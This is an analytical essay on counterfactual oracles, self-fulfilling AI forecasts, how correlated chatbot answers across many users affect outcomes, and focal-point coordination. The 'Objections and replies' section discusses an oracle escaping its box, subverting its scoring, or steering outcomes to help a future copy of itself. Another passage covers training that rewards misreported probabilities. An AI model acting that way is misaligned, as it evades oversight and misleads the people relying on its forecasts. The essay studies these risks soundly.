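Erasure is simple when one oracle answers one team. But thousands of people may ask a public assistant the same question in different words, and hiding the answer from one of them achieves almost nothing. If a developer withheld the company forecast from a random 1% of users, the other 99% would still read it. The company would earn about 7.78, and the system would score the hidden answers against that figure instead of the profit of 6 the company would earn if nobody read the forecast. To work, erasure has to cover every user, every wording and every earlier copy of the answer until the outcome is known.

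The erasure also has to cover other oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke warned against putting the question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might then predict what happens once people have read the second one's answer. They had in mind a single team that might break its own rule, but with several competing assistants this can happen without anyone breaking a rule, since a user who gets no answer from ChatGPT can ask Claude or Gemini.

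Forum discussions of the design raised the case of several groups who each build a counterfactual oracle for the stock market and make their erasures independently. In the company example, suppose two oracles have the same readers, who react to whichever forecast they can see. While oracle B's answer is hidden, oracle A publishes 6, so the company earns 7.8 and B learns to answer 7.8. When A's answer is hidden, B's published 7.8 leads to a profit of 8.88, and A learns to answer 8.88. The next figure is about 9.53, and the forecasts continue towards 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was supposed to avoid, even though each oracle is properly built.

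The oracles would avoid this if they shared one random draw, so that all of them erased their answers to the same questions. If each instead erases 1% of its answers independently, two oracles both erase their answers once in 10,000 questions, and three all do so once in a million.

Even when an oracle's answer is perfectly erased, the outcome may not show what would have happened without a forecast. If a service that people consult daily suddenly declines to discuss a bank, depositors may take the silence as bad news. The oracle would then learn to predict how people behave when it refuses to answer, rather than how they would behave if nobody had asked.

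A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, and the more people rely on the oracle, the less that world resembles the real one. Such a prediction is useful to engineers who want to know whether a dam will fail if they do nothing. But someone deciding whether to drive to a festival wants to know how crowded it will be, given that everyone else has looked it up too. Readers who don't realise that the oracle ignores this effect will treat its answer as an ordinary forecast.

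Armstrong (2019) showed in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that the oracle needs no reward function. A system that predicts the next item in a series can do the same job if its input includes a special message whenever an erasure occurs. Its operators can then ask for one prediction with the message and one without it, and the difference estimates how much publication would change the outcome. This by-product of the design may prove more useful than the answers, because it is roughly what a developer would need to decide which questions require care. But the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the system knows its readers.

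### Objections and replies

Much of the forum criticism concerned a superintelligent oracle that tries to escape. One objection was that the design moves the difficulty elsewhere, since someone must still build a box and an automatic scoring system that a far more intelligent machine can't subvert, and nobody is allowed to look during an erasure. Defenders replied that the scoring system can be very simple, a comparison between two recorded numbers, so there is little to attack. They also thought that most of AI safety needs clever engineering, so this proposal shouldn't be singled out for needing it. The critics wanted an analysis of why manipulation arises and why this design would remove the causes, and I think that request was only half met.

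Another objection was that a sufficiently intelligent oracle might predict that a nearly identical copy of itself will face a similar question tomorrow, and might use today's published answer to help that copy. The reward formula rules this out only if the oracle optimizes only for the current question. Defenders accepted this condition and admitted that it may be hard to ensure.

A more practical complaint was that feedback would be scarce. If 1% of answers are erased, the other 99% receive a reward of zero, however good they were, and these zeros could confuse the learning process. Skipping them in training solves that, as the critic who raised the problem agreed, but the critic then wondered what the idea added to training a model in private and releasing it afterwards. The best reply was that the erased cases are a random sample of the questions people are asking now, chosen after the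 oracle has answered. The training cases therefore resemble the ones that matter and continue to do so as the world changes, which a fixed set of old questions can't guarantee.

The objection most relevant to present systems is about generalisation. Training a model on predictions that cannot affect outcomes never rewards self-fulfilling ones. But a capable enough model might work out that such predictions exist, and nobody knows how it would then behave when people do read its answers. One participant found this far-fetched and was more worried about AI agents. Neither side had experimental evidence.

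### How AI forecasters learn today

Current training methods come close to erasure. Developers mostly teach language models to forecast using questions whose outcomes are already known. They hide everything published after a chosen date from the model, then score its answer. The answer can't affect the outcome it is scored on. For example, an answer given in 2026 can't change who became prime minister of Ukraine in 2025.

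The main reason for this approach is that waiting for events to resolve is too slow for training, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with known answers, then trained a model with a reward that combined accuracy with a version of the Brier score. When they rewarded accuracy alone, the model's probabilities became less reliable. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a similar method with a logarithmic score. The model makes four predictions for each event, and training reinforces those that score above the average of the four.

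Other developers take their questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a small model on more than 2,100 such questions with a Brier reward and let it search for its own evidence. It slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5% of the running cost. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, had a model forecast 1,028 events at several dates before each outcome, using only news available at the time. On one benchmark its Brier penalty fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (The scale is different for questions with many possible answers.)

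Ye and colleagues also found that training can reward a forecaster for misreporting its probabilities even when its forecasts don't influence the outcome. A popular training method divides each score by the spread of scores within the group of attempts. That spread can depend on which outcome occurred, so the division can give some outcomes more weight than others and change which probability earns the highest reward. In their tests, dropping the division improved the probabilities and hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right. A proper scoring rule therefore guarantees little if other steps in training distort the scores.

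On this evidence, training gives present forecasting models no incentive to steer events. But they resemble a counterfactual oracle only imperfectly. The forecasts of the model in training could not have affected the outcomes in its training data, but other forecasters' could, and Polymarket's own prices were public throughout. The data also come from a time when fewer people consulted AI forecasts. If those forecasts become more influential, models trained on old questions will underestimate the reaction to them, much as the deluded oracle did.

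Live feedback would change the incentive in a way that depends on how forecasts are published and scored. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, the developer publishes one, and training scores all eight against the resulting outcome. If the published attempt made the event more predictable, most of the others benefit too, so subtracting the group's average removes much of the advantage. Training then mainly favours forecasts close to the outcome, which leads towards a fixed point. But if the developer published different forecasts in eight similar towns and compared their scores, the forecast that steered its town most successfully would score highest, and training would reinforce it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues for training forecasters on a far larger scale and lists self-fulfilling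 predictions among the problems still to solve.

### How good the best AI forecasters are

The incentive matters more as forecasts improve, because people are more likely to act on forecasts from a source with a good record, which makes the reaction slope steeper.

By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable on its benchmark from superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Hindustan Times). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that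 ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

Some forecasters dispute the word "parity". Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares improving machines with human forecasts it last collected in 2024, a weakness the institute acknowledges. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for questions taken from betting markets. None of the 527 forecasters it had tested by August clearly beat that price, and neither did the superforecasters. A forecaster that only matches the market gives readers little information beyond the market price, and so little reason to react. Most questions people ask an assistant have no market, so the assistant's forecast may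 be the only one they see.

People also don't need a specialist service to get these forecasts. The blogger Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that most of the leading systems are ordinary models such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides them through a long research process. In November, Alexander put the general models about six months behind the specialised ones in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

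To steer an outcome, a forecaster must also predict how it would differ if the forecast were different. AI systems are weaker at this. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the systems still trailed the top superforecasters. To measure progress, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see how the result differs.

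## Whether millions of readers really receive the same answer

Each forecast described so far was a single published number that everyone saw. An AI assistant writes a new reply each time somebody asks, and two people who type the same question usually get different text. If the replies differ enough, the reactions of a million readers could mostly cancel out, leaving the assistant with little effect on the outcome.

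### What makes replies differ, and what makes them alike

A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then draws one at random, so the same question can produce a different reply each time. The wording of the question also affects the reply. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), a test with 250 queries, the odds of a reply naming a given brand were 1.7 times as high for open, exploratory questions as for direct ones. They were about a quarter lower when the user asked for a comparison.

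The user's language can have a larger effect. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three models for their top five brands in several kinds of skincare. The leading brands appeared in every list when the question was in English, but the sunscreen brand EltaMD appeared in at most a fifth of the lists when it was in Chinese.

Assistants can also draw on a user's earlier conversations. *AI knows who you should vote for*, an article from the Dutch news site IO+, describes a test in which Gemini changed its voting advice partly because of the chat history.

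Other influences make replies more alike. Everyone who uses the same version of an assistant gets replies from the same weights, the billions of numbers that set the probability of each possible next word. Rival companies also train their models on much of the same public text.

Live search and new model versions can make answers either more varied or more alike. Two users may get different web pages about a phone, but if only one recent article discusses a troubled bank, most searches about the bank will probably find it. A new version makes this month's replies differ from last month's, but it changes them for all its users at about the same time.

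The last stages of training can make even rival models agree. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models for one-name answers to questions about 42 kinds of product and service. The models most often answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand and Brooks when asked to recommend one. On average, the most common brand in a category received between 60% and 76% of the answers, depending on the wording of the question. When Parikh asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick, the most common answer changed in 26 of the 42 categories, usually from the market leader to a smaller brand, and models from all the major companies made the same kind of switch.

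Parikh looked for the cause in three open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Most of the change came when the models learned which of two replies is better. The examples at that stage hardly mention brands, but other AI models had helped decide which replies counted as better. In one of the three models, where GPT-4o was the judge, this stage moved the picks about 8 percentage points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends. The margin of error runs from 2 to 14 points, so this is at best part of the explanation.

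### Why correlation matters more than wording

Suppose each reader gets a numerical forecast whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two readers have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error over N readers is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The formula follows from splitting each error into a part that all readers share, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The private parts are independent, so averaging N of them divides their variance by N. The shared part is the same in every reply, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

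The table shows the error that remains after averaging the replies to a million readers, if a single reply typically misses by 10 points (its standard deviation). The last column gives the number of fully independent replies whose average would be just as unreliable.

| Correlation ρ | Share of one reader's variance that remains | Typical miss of the average | Equivalent number of independent replies |
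|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.01 points | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1 point | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 3.2 points | 10 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 7.7 points | 1.7 |
| 1 | 100% | 10 points | 1 |

A correlation of 0.01 between replies would be almost impossible to notice by comparing a few of them, but it makes the average of a million replies no more reliable than the average of a hundred independent ones. At 0.6, the average of a million replies is nearly as unreliable as a single reply.

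In the festival example, if each person reacts in proportion to the number they read, the average reply has the same effect as a single published forecast of that number. If half the region reads and acts on replies that average 400, 450 visitors still come, whether every reply is 400 or they range from 300 to 500.

Varied replies help more when readers share a cut-off. Suppose everyone stays at home after reading a figure above 400. If they all read 401, the field will be empty. If the replies are scattered around 401, only about half the readers will stay away, and that share will grow gradually as the average reply rises. Scattered replies can therefore remove the sudden drop in attendance that leaves some forecasters with no correct answer to publish.

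Random draws have little effect on how many users get each answer. If an assistant has a 60% chance of picking Brooks each time, nobody can be sure what the next reply will be. But among a million users, the number who get Brooks will almost certainly be within 2,000 of 600,000. The model's weights set the 60%, and the draws only determine which users get which answer.

Competition between assistants also does less than one might hope to make users' errors independent. Suppose three assistants are equally popular, and the correlation between two users' errors is 0.8 if they use the same assistant and 0.5 if they use different ones. The average correlation over all pairs of users is then 0.6, and adding more assistants of the same kind could never bring it below 0.5.

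### Product lists that hardly ever match

The best evidence that people receive different answers comes from shopping recommendations. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports a test by SparkToro, a market research company, and Gumshoe.ai, a start-up that tracks AI answers. Six hundred volunteers ran 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times in total. The prompts included requests for chef's knives under $300 and for recent science-fiction novels. Identical prompts almost never produced the same list twice, and the lists ranged from two or three items to more than ten.

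Communicate Online's *AI brand recommendations vary, marketers warned on tracking tools* reports that how often a given brand appeared varied much less. The two findings are compatible. Suppose the best-known of ten brands has a 90% chance of appearing in a list, and each of the other nine has a 50% chance. Two lists will contain the same brands only about once in 600 comparisons, but nine in ten users will see the best-known brand.

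Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, measured how much the products named in different replies overlapped, which is a less demanding test than an exact match. They took 117 questions that people had asked chatbots and put each one three times to the public versions of ChatGPT and Gemini and to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. For each pair of replies from the same system to the same question, they calculated the share of all the products named that appeared in both. This overlap averaged 18% for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. These figures are slightly too low because the method counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

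ChatGPT's replies differed from one another about as much as they differed from those of AI Overviews. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5.4% of the sites they displayed, and in about three-quarters of comparisons they shared none.

None of this variety came from personalisation, since the researchers started each chatbot conversation logged out and with no history. Two friends with different shopping lists may think the assistant tailored its advice to each of them, even though either would have got an equally different list by asking again. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) separates personalisation from this random variation by asking each question ten times for each of several imaginary customers, then measuring how much less the lists overlap between customers than between repeats for the same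 customer.

The shopping tests seem to conflict with Parikh's finding that a single brand is named in 60% or more of the answers. But Parikh asked short questions and allowed only one name, while the real questions left room for several specific models of phone or laptop. The results suggest that assistants often agree on a favourite brand but vary in what else they list.

### How similar open-ended replies are

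In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 replies to each request from each model. To measure similarity, they converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, with identical texts scoring 1. Replies from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

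In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed that these scores exaggerate how similar the replies are. Jiang and colleagues had used replies to unrelated requests as their baseline, and those score between 0.1 and 0.2. But two replies to the same request score about 0.7 even when their ideas are quite different, for example when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. The original pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remains.

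Schaeffer and colleagues also found that time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. A river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 metaphors for time, but people have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither team measured how often people make it today. Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people, and found that language models' replies on creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did (cited in Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*).

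### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues studied whether models choose the same wrong answer, which is closer to a shared forecast than similar metaphors are. They used results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

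An agreement rate of 60% comes to 0.4 on a scale where chance is 0 and full agreement is 1, so it is not the same as a correlation of 0.6. The result from the second leaderboard comes to about 0.34 on that scale. Part of the agreement may come from wrong options that would tempt anyone.

In a further test, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and compared some of the ratings with ones made by people. For an average pair of models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. The true figure is probably lower, because an eccentric human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction. Two people using the same model would presumably get more similar errors than two people using different ones.

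Kim and colleagues were studying mistakes, so they left out the questions that both models answered correctly. But a forecast that would have come true if nobody had read it can also change the outcome once people read it, so studies of errors understate how often readers receive the same answer.

Economists and computer scientists have studied shared mistakes mainly in hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) examines algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. It shows that each firm can gain by switching to a more accurate algorithm, but that the firms can end up with worse employees overall than if each had relied on its own, less accurate judgement. A second recruiter who judges independently may spot a good applicant whom the first one missed, which can't happen if both use the same ranking.

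Shared judgements can also lead every employer to reject the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each using a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants and interviewing the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview at all, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had picked interviewees at random. Some of the difference is justified, because good recruiters working independently would also agree on the weakest applicants.

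The harm from monoculture depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one model of hiring and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in that model. These models treat an applicant's ability as fixed, whatever the algorithm predicts, so they measure the harm from shared mistakes but leave out the effect of a prediction that changes its own outcome.

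### Voting advice that differs but leans the same way

The Dutch data protection authority tested the voting advice of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat before the parliamentary election of October 2025. It gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, asked which party each voter should choose, and compared the answers with those of two established questionnaires that match voters to parties (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025).

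*AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. If every profile had led to its own party, those two of the 15 parties in parliament would have received about 13% of the recommendations. The Christian Democrats and several smaller parties almost never came first, even for voters whose views matched theirs exactly.

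The chatbots gave different voters different answers, generally sending those on the left to one party and those on the right to another. But their mistakes favoured these same two parties, the two forecasters expected to win the most seats. Advice tailored to each user can therefore still shift the overall vote.

A German test found the same pattern in a milder form. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, told Gemini 3 Flash what 6,022 voters thought about taxes, immigration and climate change, and how much each issue mattered to them. They compared its advice with the result of a formula that uses experts' ratings of the parties' positions to pick the party closest to each voter. The two agreed for just under 70% of voters.

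The remaining errors did not cancel out. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with 19% for the formula, and the left-wing Die Linke to 2%, compared with 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to voters whom the formula had matched with other parties on the right. Atkinson and Saproza submitted the voters in files of 20, so Gemini's lean toward the AfD might be different in ordinary conversations.

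The political positions a model expresses are a poor guide to which way its voting advice will lean. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' positions with parties' votes in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. Across model families and languages, the models' positions most closely matched the votes of progressive left-wing parties, and in the Netherlands they matched those of the PVV and another far-right party least. Yet chatbots recommended the PVV most often in the Dutch authority's test, with 30% of first choices, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

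The chatbots' lean can also depend on how people ask. In the test IO+ described, ChatGPT recommended the centrist party D66, Grok usually recommended the centre-right VVD, and Microsoft's Copilot declined to advise. In the authority's test, neither party often came first.

### Which questions get a shared answer

Readers are most likely to receive the same answer when they ask about a single public event, such as whether a certain bank will fail or who will win an election, because their circumstances hardly affect the answer and the assistants draw on much the same evidence. The support for this is indirect, since the tests above measured brands, metaphors, exam answers and voting advice, and none compared the probabilities that different users get for the same future event. But exam questions, like these forecasts, have one correct answer, and the models' errors on them were clearly correlated.

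It also holds for short requests for a single recommendation, at least in aggregate. Individual users may get different brands, but a brand recommended in 60% of answers can still sell out.

Answers overlap much less when readers ask for long lists or ask detailed personal questions. A runner who mentions an old knee injury, wide feet and a small budget gives the assistant reasons to recommend something other than its usual choice. But the Dutch and German tests show that errors don't necessarily cancel out when users supply personal details.

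Answers to local questions can vary widely or be nearly the same, because models have less information about small places. In a follow-up before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, the authority found that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones, as Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*. A model with little information about a town may repeat the same few names, and then most residents who ask will get one of them.

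## Shared answers as focal points: when readers expect others to follow

Readers who receive the same answer may still not act on it, because acting often makes sense only if enough others do the same. Each reader therefore has to guess what the others know and what they will do.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of guess in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Common Knowledge* (2001), a couple lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Each has to guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is guessing too, so the husband can't just go where he would like to wait, or even where he thinks his wife would. They will probably find each other if some spot is so obvious that each can be sure it is obvious to both. That spot is a focal point, the option people choose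 because they expect others to choose it.

A focal point need not be better than the alternatives. In another of Schelling's games, two people win a prize if both choose heads or both choose tails, and people do well by choosing heads. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, point out that the words "heads" and "tails" don't help when players must choose different sides to win, because neither player knows which side to take.

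An assistant's answer can therefore bring people together without telling them anything useful. If everyone in a town asks where to watch the fireworks and hears "the bridge", the bridge becomes the place to look for friends, even if the view is poor. Economists call an irrelevant signal that coordinates people a "sunspot". (William Jevons, who introduced sunspots to economics in the nineteenth century, believed that they really did affect an agricultural economy.)

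### What common knowledge adds

Suppose every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor, Peter, will be late. Philosophers call this mutual knowledge. Each student may still think that nobody else knows. Then one student says aloud, "Peter told me he will be late again." The students learn nothing new about Peter, but the remark makes the fact common knowledge.

Common knowledge involves an endless series of thoughts about what others know, which nobody can think through. The philosopher David Lewis addressed this problem in *Convention* (1969) with a public event that meets three conditions. Everyone has reason to believe the event happened. The event gives everyone reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it happened. It also gives everyone reason to believe some further fact, such as that Peter will be late. If people know that they reason alike, the whole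 series follows from these conditions without anyone having to work through it. A private message can easily meet the first and third conditions but usually fails the second.

Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge" because what people "know" in this sense may be false. A mistaken answer that everyone has seen can coordinate people just as well as a correct one.

The political scientist Michael Chwe used the same idea to explain ceremonies and advertising, first in *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (Chwe, 1998) and then in the book *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001). Each person at a mass ceremony can see that the rest of the crowd is watching, and people sitting in an inward-facing circle can see that the others are paying attention. Chwe also found that advertisers pay more per viewer for large audiences, and that the products most likely to be advertised this way are those whose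 appeal depends on other people using them. Someone who sees an advertisement for a new technical standard during a very popular programme learns about the standard and that millions of others have just heard of it.

Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and two colleagues tested how much this matters in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014). Participants imagined they were bakers who could make dinner rolls for a small, safe profit or hot dog buns for a larger one. The buns would pay off only if the butcher made hot dogs, and the butcher would do so only when the price was high. The Association for Psychological Science gives the results in *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*. When a messenger told participants the price and they had no reason to think the butcher knew it, about 10% made buns. Just under half did so when both sides knew the price but one was unaware of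 how much the other knew. When a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone, about 90% made buns. The price was equally favorable in every case, so the difference came from what participants thought the butcher knew.

### An election in which either answer comes true

Suppose that 40% of voters favour candidate A, 32% favour B and 28% favour C, and that the candidate with the most votes wins. Supporters of B and C all rank A last. If everyone votes for their favourite, A wins, although 60% of voters would prefer either B or C.

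Many of these voters ask an assistant which candidate can beat A. If the answer is B, some of C's supporters switch, and B passes A once more than 8 of C's 28 points (about 29%) have moved. If the answer is C, some of B's supporters switch, and C passes A once more than 12 of B's 32 points (37.5%) have moved. Either answer can be self-fulfilling, and so can the answer that nobody can beat A, because it gives the other 60% no candidate to unite behind.

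A supporter of C who votes for B gives up voting for their favourite, which is worthwhile only if enough others switch for B to have a chance. A voter who believes that nobody else received the advice will expect B to finish 8 points behind A, and might as well stay with C. If thousands of people read the same advice and each reasons this way, A wins, even though the advice would have worked if they had known about one another.

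The assistant also has to reach enough of C's supporters. If only 50% of them ask it, about 57% of those who ask must follow its advice for B to pass A. If 30% ask, about 95% of those who ask must follow it.

When assistants give different advice, the effects can cancel out. Suppose 40% of both groups follow whatever advice they receive. If everyone hears "B", B wins with 43.2% of the vote, and if everyone hears "C", C wins with 40.8%. But if half of the voters hear "B" and half hear "C", B gets 31.2% and C gets 28.8%, so A wins. With these numbers, about 87% of the advice must name B for B to win, and about 97% must name C for C to win. A slight lean in an assistant's answers can shift an average, as the correlations between replies showed, but it may be far too weak to unite a divided majority.

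### How much weight people give to an answer everyone has seen

Voters must choose one candidate or another, but many decisions are a matter of degree, such as what price to ask for a house. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modeled such decisions by assuming that people want both to be right and to be close to everyone else. They based the model on a newspaper contest described by the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a set of photographs and whoever comes closest to the average choice wins.

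In the model, each person has some private evidence and also sees one public signal. The precision of a piece of evidence is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The public signal has precision α and the private evidence has precision β. A number r, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about matching one another. The best choice for each person is

(1 − r) × own best estimate of the truth + r × expected average choice of the others

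To find the result, suppose everyone gives the public signal a weight of w and their own evidence the remaining weight of 1 − w. Private errors cancel out in a large population. A person therefore expects the others' average choice to be w times the public signal plus (1 − w) times that person's own estimate of the truth. The choices are consistent only if this person's best weight is also w, which happens when

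w = α/[α + β(1 − r)]

If people cared only about being right, r would be 0 and the public signal's weight would equal its share of the total precision, α/(α + β). Any wish to match others raises that weight.

Suppose all the owners on a street of identical houses, each worth £400,000, want to sell. A public AI answer values each house at £500,000. The owners also have their own evidence, which is right on average, and each owner's evidence is as precise as the public answer usually is.

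| Importance of matching others (r) | Weight on the public answer | Average asking price | Fall in expected squared error due to having a public answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | £450,000 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | £467,000 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | £491,000 | 17% |

When matching others matters most, nearly all of the mistake ends up in the asking prices, even though each owner reasons sensibly. An owner who has seen the public answer of £500,000, but whose own evidence points to £400,000, will estimate the true value at £450,000. That owner expects the neighbours' private evidence to average £450,000 too, but knows they have all seen the public answer, and so expects their estimates to average £475,000. By the same reasoning, the owner expects the neighbours to think that the average estimate is £487,500. Each further step brings the figure closer to the public answer, because that answer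 is the only evidence everybody shares.

Morris and Shin concluded that public information can be too effective, and added that people who rely on it heavily have less reason to gather evidence of their own. If the owners stopped consulting local agents because the assistant's figure seemed good enough, their private evidence would get worse and they would rely even more on the public answer.

The opposite happens when people want to differ from one another, as drivers do when looking for an empty road. In that version of the model, people give the public signal less weight than its precision justifies and rely more on their private information.

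### Svensson's defence of publishing

Many readers, including *The Economist*, took Morris and Shin's result as a warning that central banks should say less. Svensson (2006), in a comment with the same title, *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that the model nearly always favours saying more. Making the public signal slightly more precise does harm only if

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The right-hand side is at most 1/8, when r is 3/4, so the public signal's error variance must be more than eight times that of one person's private evidence. If an owner's own estimate typically misses by £20,000, the public answer would have to miss by more than about £57,000. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on analysis than any private forecaster.

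Svensson also found that people are better off with a public signal than without one if it is as precise as their private evidence, however much they care about matching others. The table's last column shows this benefit, averaged over good and bad answers. Overreaction removes much of this benefit when r is 0.9, but the expected squared error is still 17% lower than without the public answer.

Morris, Shin and Tong, in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted these conclusions but raised two reservations. First, when r is close to 1, the public signal has to be almost as precise as private evidence before it is better than silence. It needs at least 80% of that precision when r is 0.9. Second, the original model assumes that public and private errors are independent. If a flawed conventional wisdom has shaped both, a more precise public signal can leave people worse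 off. They warn that a central bank which has been very successful at shaping beliefs will look to the market for guidance and "see merely its own reflection".

*Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2007) found that the case against disclosure becomes considerably stronger if the central bank also acts on the economy directly. That result doesn't apply to an assistant that only answers questions, but shared errors are still a problem because the assistant may have learned from the same articles its users have read.

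Svensson's argument is convincing for well-studied subjects, where an assistant can draw on more evidence than most of its users have, but it is weaker for local ones. Residents may have far better evidence about their town's housing market than a model with only two old listings to draw on. A public answer eight times as noisy as private evidence is therefore easier to imagine for such a market than at a central bank.

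### Whether a private chat can create common knowledge

Morris and Shin assume that everyone knows the signal is public, but users of an assistant may not know this. If each owner on the street believes that the assistant made a separate estimate for them, with an independent error, they treat the answer as a second piece of private evidence and give it a weight of 0.5 whatever the value of r. The same mistaken figure of £500,000 then leads to an average asking price of £450,000, compared with £491,000 for a public announcement when r is 0.9. Users who don't realise that they share an answer are partly protected from its mistakes, but they also miss the chance to coordinate.

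*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) describes residents of an apartment building who each see someone vandalising the courtyard through a gap in their curtains. All of them know about it, but none can tell who else does. People who ask an assistant the same question in separate chats are in much the same position.

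In one of the experiments, participants watched videos in which two security guards saw a coffee spill. In some videos the guards could see each other, and in others each was hidden behind a bookshelf. When the guards could see each other, 89.5% of participants agreed that each knew that the other knew about the spill, knew that the other knew this, and so on without end. When the guards were hidden, 17.5% still agreed, although nothing in the videos justified it. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that such mistakes contribute to panic buying and bank runs. Some users of a private chat may likewise assume, without evidence, that everyone else has received the same warning.

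AI summaries above search results are somewhat more public. People know that many others use the same search engine, so they can reasonably guess that others have seen a summary. But they can't see those readers, and the text may differ, as it did in the shopping tests.

Replies from Grok on the social network X come closest to the loudspeaker. When a user mentions Grok in a post, its answer appears in the same thread, often with a view count and comments from people who have read it. Anyone who opens the thread can see that others have seen the answer, which is Lewis's second condition. But this is common knowledge only among the thread's readers, who may be a small and unusual part of the electorate or of a bank's customers.

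A private answer can also become public later, for instance when somebody posts a screenshot or a newspaper reports what a chatbot recommended. And if asking an assistant becomes the normal way to settle some question, people may expect others to have the same answer without seeing them read it. They would be relying on a convention in Lewis's sense, and they would also have to believe that the assistant gives everyone the same answer, which is often false.

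### Experiments with private and shared suggestions

Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012), in *You Better Play 7*, tested whether a suggestion works without common knowledge. Ninety students in Rome played in pairs, with a new partner each round. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7. If both chose 7, each earned 13 points, and if both chose 1, each earned 7 points. A player who chose 7 while the partner chose 1 earned only 1 point, so high numbers could pay more but were riskier.

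After three rounds, some groups received a suggestion to choose 7. Without a suggestion, both players chose 7 in 13.8% of the later games. The share was 27.3% when the suggestion appeared privately on every player's screen and 28.8% when the experimenter read it aloud, so making it public hardly helped. The share was highest, at 52%, when players also had to forward the suggestion to their partner and received a notice that the partner had read it.

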